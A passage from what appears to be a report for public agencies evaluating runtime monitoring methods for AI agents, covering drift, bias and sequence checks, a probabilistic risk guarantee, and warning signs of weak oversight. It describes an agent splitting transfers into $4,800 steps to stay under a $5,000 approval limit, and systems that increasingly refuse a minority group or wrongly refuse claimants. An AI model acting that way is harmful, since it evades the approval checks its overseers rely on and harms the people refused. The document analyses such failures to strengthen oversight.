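- *U*, for uncertainty, measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from a reference period.
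- *SB*, for structural bias, compares how often the controls block actions for one group of people and for everyone else.
- *RG*, for reality gap, covers harmless steps that add up to something harmful, such as five transfers of $4,800 that each stay under a $5,000 approval limit.

If the margins shrink, an automatic controller can tighten the limits or stop the agent, but it can't loosen them.

The formula looks more precise than the method is. Drift is measured in bits, bias is a difference between percentages, and the sequence check gives a pass or a fail, so the parts have no common unit. In practice the software compares each one with its own threshold. Marín and Chaudhary call the rule a design principle, not a theorem. They haven't measured how often the method catches failures or raises false alarms. They did compare it with eleven documented failures of AI agents, and rated its coverage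 as high for two, partial for eight and low for one.

One of Marín and Chaudhary's worked examples resembles the benefits case. A lending system gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. The method combines its safety margins into a single index and extends the trend to predict when the index will reach zero. After 300 applications, it predicts that this will take about 1,219 more. But the gap between the groups will pass its limit of 25 percentage points after only 181 more. The forecast is late because healthy margins elsewhere offset the failing one in the index. In the example, a separate target for the gap triggers the intervention. Marín and Chaudhary call the late forecast conservative, but it errs in the dangerous direction by overestimating the time left. They also say they would rather overestimate risk, yet their thresholds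 adapt to rewards that penalise a false alarm twice as heavily as a missed problem. Few benefits agencies could defend allowing a 25-point gap.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, treat risk as a hidden state that software infers from a system's inputs and outputs. They define risk as expected harm and divide it approximately among the data, the hardware and the model. Each component gets a rating from 0 to 1, and a rating above the component's limit triggers an intervention, such as removing a data source. Interpretability is one of the properties that determine the model's initial rating, so an opaque model can start with a higher one.

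In one example, an assistant tells a clinician that two medicines need no special monitoring. The software had given such a confident, unsourced answer a 4% chance. Its measure of surprise, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 3.2, above the alert level of 2.5. It also infers a 97.7% probability that the data component is in a risky state, so it disables a doubtful source and requires two approved sources to agree. The predicted rating then falls to 2%. All these figures are assumptions, and the software forecasts the 2% before it has seen another answer. An agency makes the same kind of forecast when it lowers its hazard score on the day it installs a new control.

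Banerjee and Raju do prove a guarantee. For each component *j* and future step *k*, the software estimates the probability *p̂* that the risk will exceed its budget. If the true probability is never more than *ε* above that estimate, and the software chooses interventions so that

$$\hat p_{j,k}+\varepsilon\le\delta_{j,k}\quad\text{for every } j \text{ and } k,\qquad \sum_{j,k}\delta_{j,k}\le\delta$$

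then all the risks stay within budget with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. With three components, ten steps and a *δ* of 5%, each allowance is 1 in 600 if the operator divides *δ* equally. Showing that an event is rarer than that takes about 1,800 independent observations in which it never happens. But nobody observes the component risks, so the operator would have to collect data on actual harm to check the assumption behind the guarantee. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the method has had no experimental test, and that attributing risk to a component requires the system to be sufficiently observable. An opaque system may not be.

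Kalman's warning that a stable system and an unstable one can fit the same record applies to both methods. A network that has wrongly refused the same kind of claimant since its first day shows no drift and causes no surprise. The methods can detect changes, but they reveal little about faults already present during the reference period.

A bound from the monthly review deserves more trust than a runtime bound because it depends on random sampling and on reviewers whose error rate the agency has measured, but it applies only to claims like those in the sample. An agency that wants to rely on a runtime bound could test it on planted faults, as researchers do with auditing tools, and count how often the true harm exceeds the bound. Until someone does this, a low runtime bound shouldn't reduce a risk rating.

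### Signs of a bad decision

A few warning signs are visible without any access to the model:

- The rating fell because logs exist, but nobody can say who reads them or what they found last month.
- The assessor defined "low" or "easily detectable" after seeing which score the project needed.
- One safeguard lowers two components of the score, with evidence for only one of them.
- Managers cite a small number of appeals as proof of accuracy, although claimants get no reasons and may not know that they can appeal.
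- Officers confirm nearly every refusal, and nobody has tested them on refusals known to be wrong.
- The trial results belong to a version that the vendor has since replaced.
- The agency rejected a readable model as less accurate without ever building one.
- Nobody has the authority to switch the system off, or the staff who used to do the work have left.
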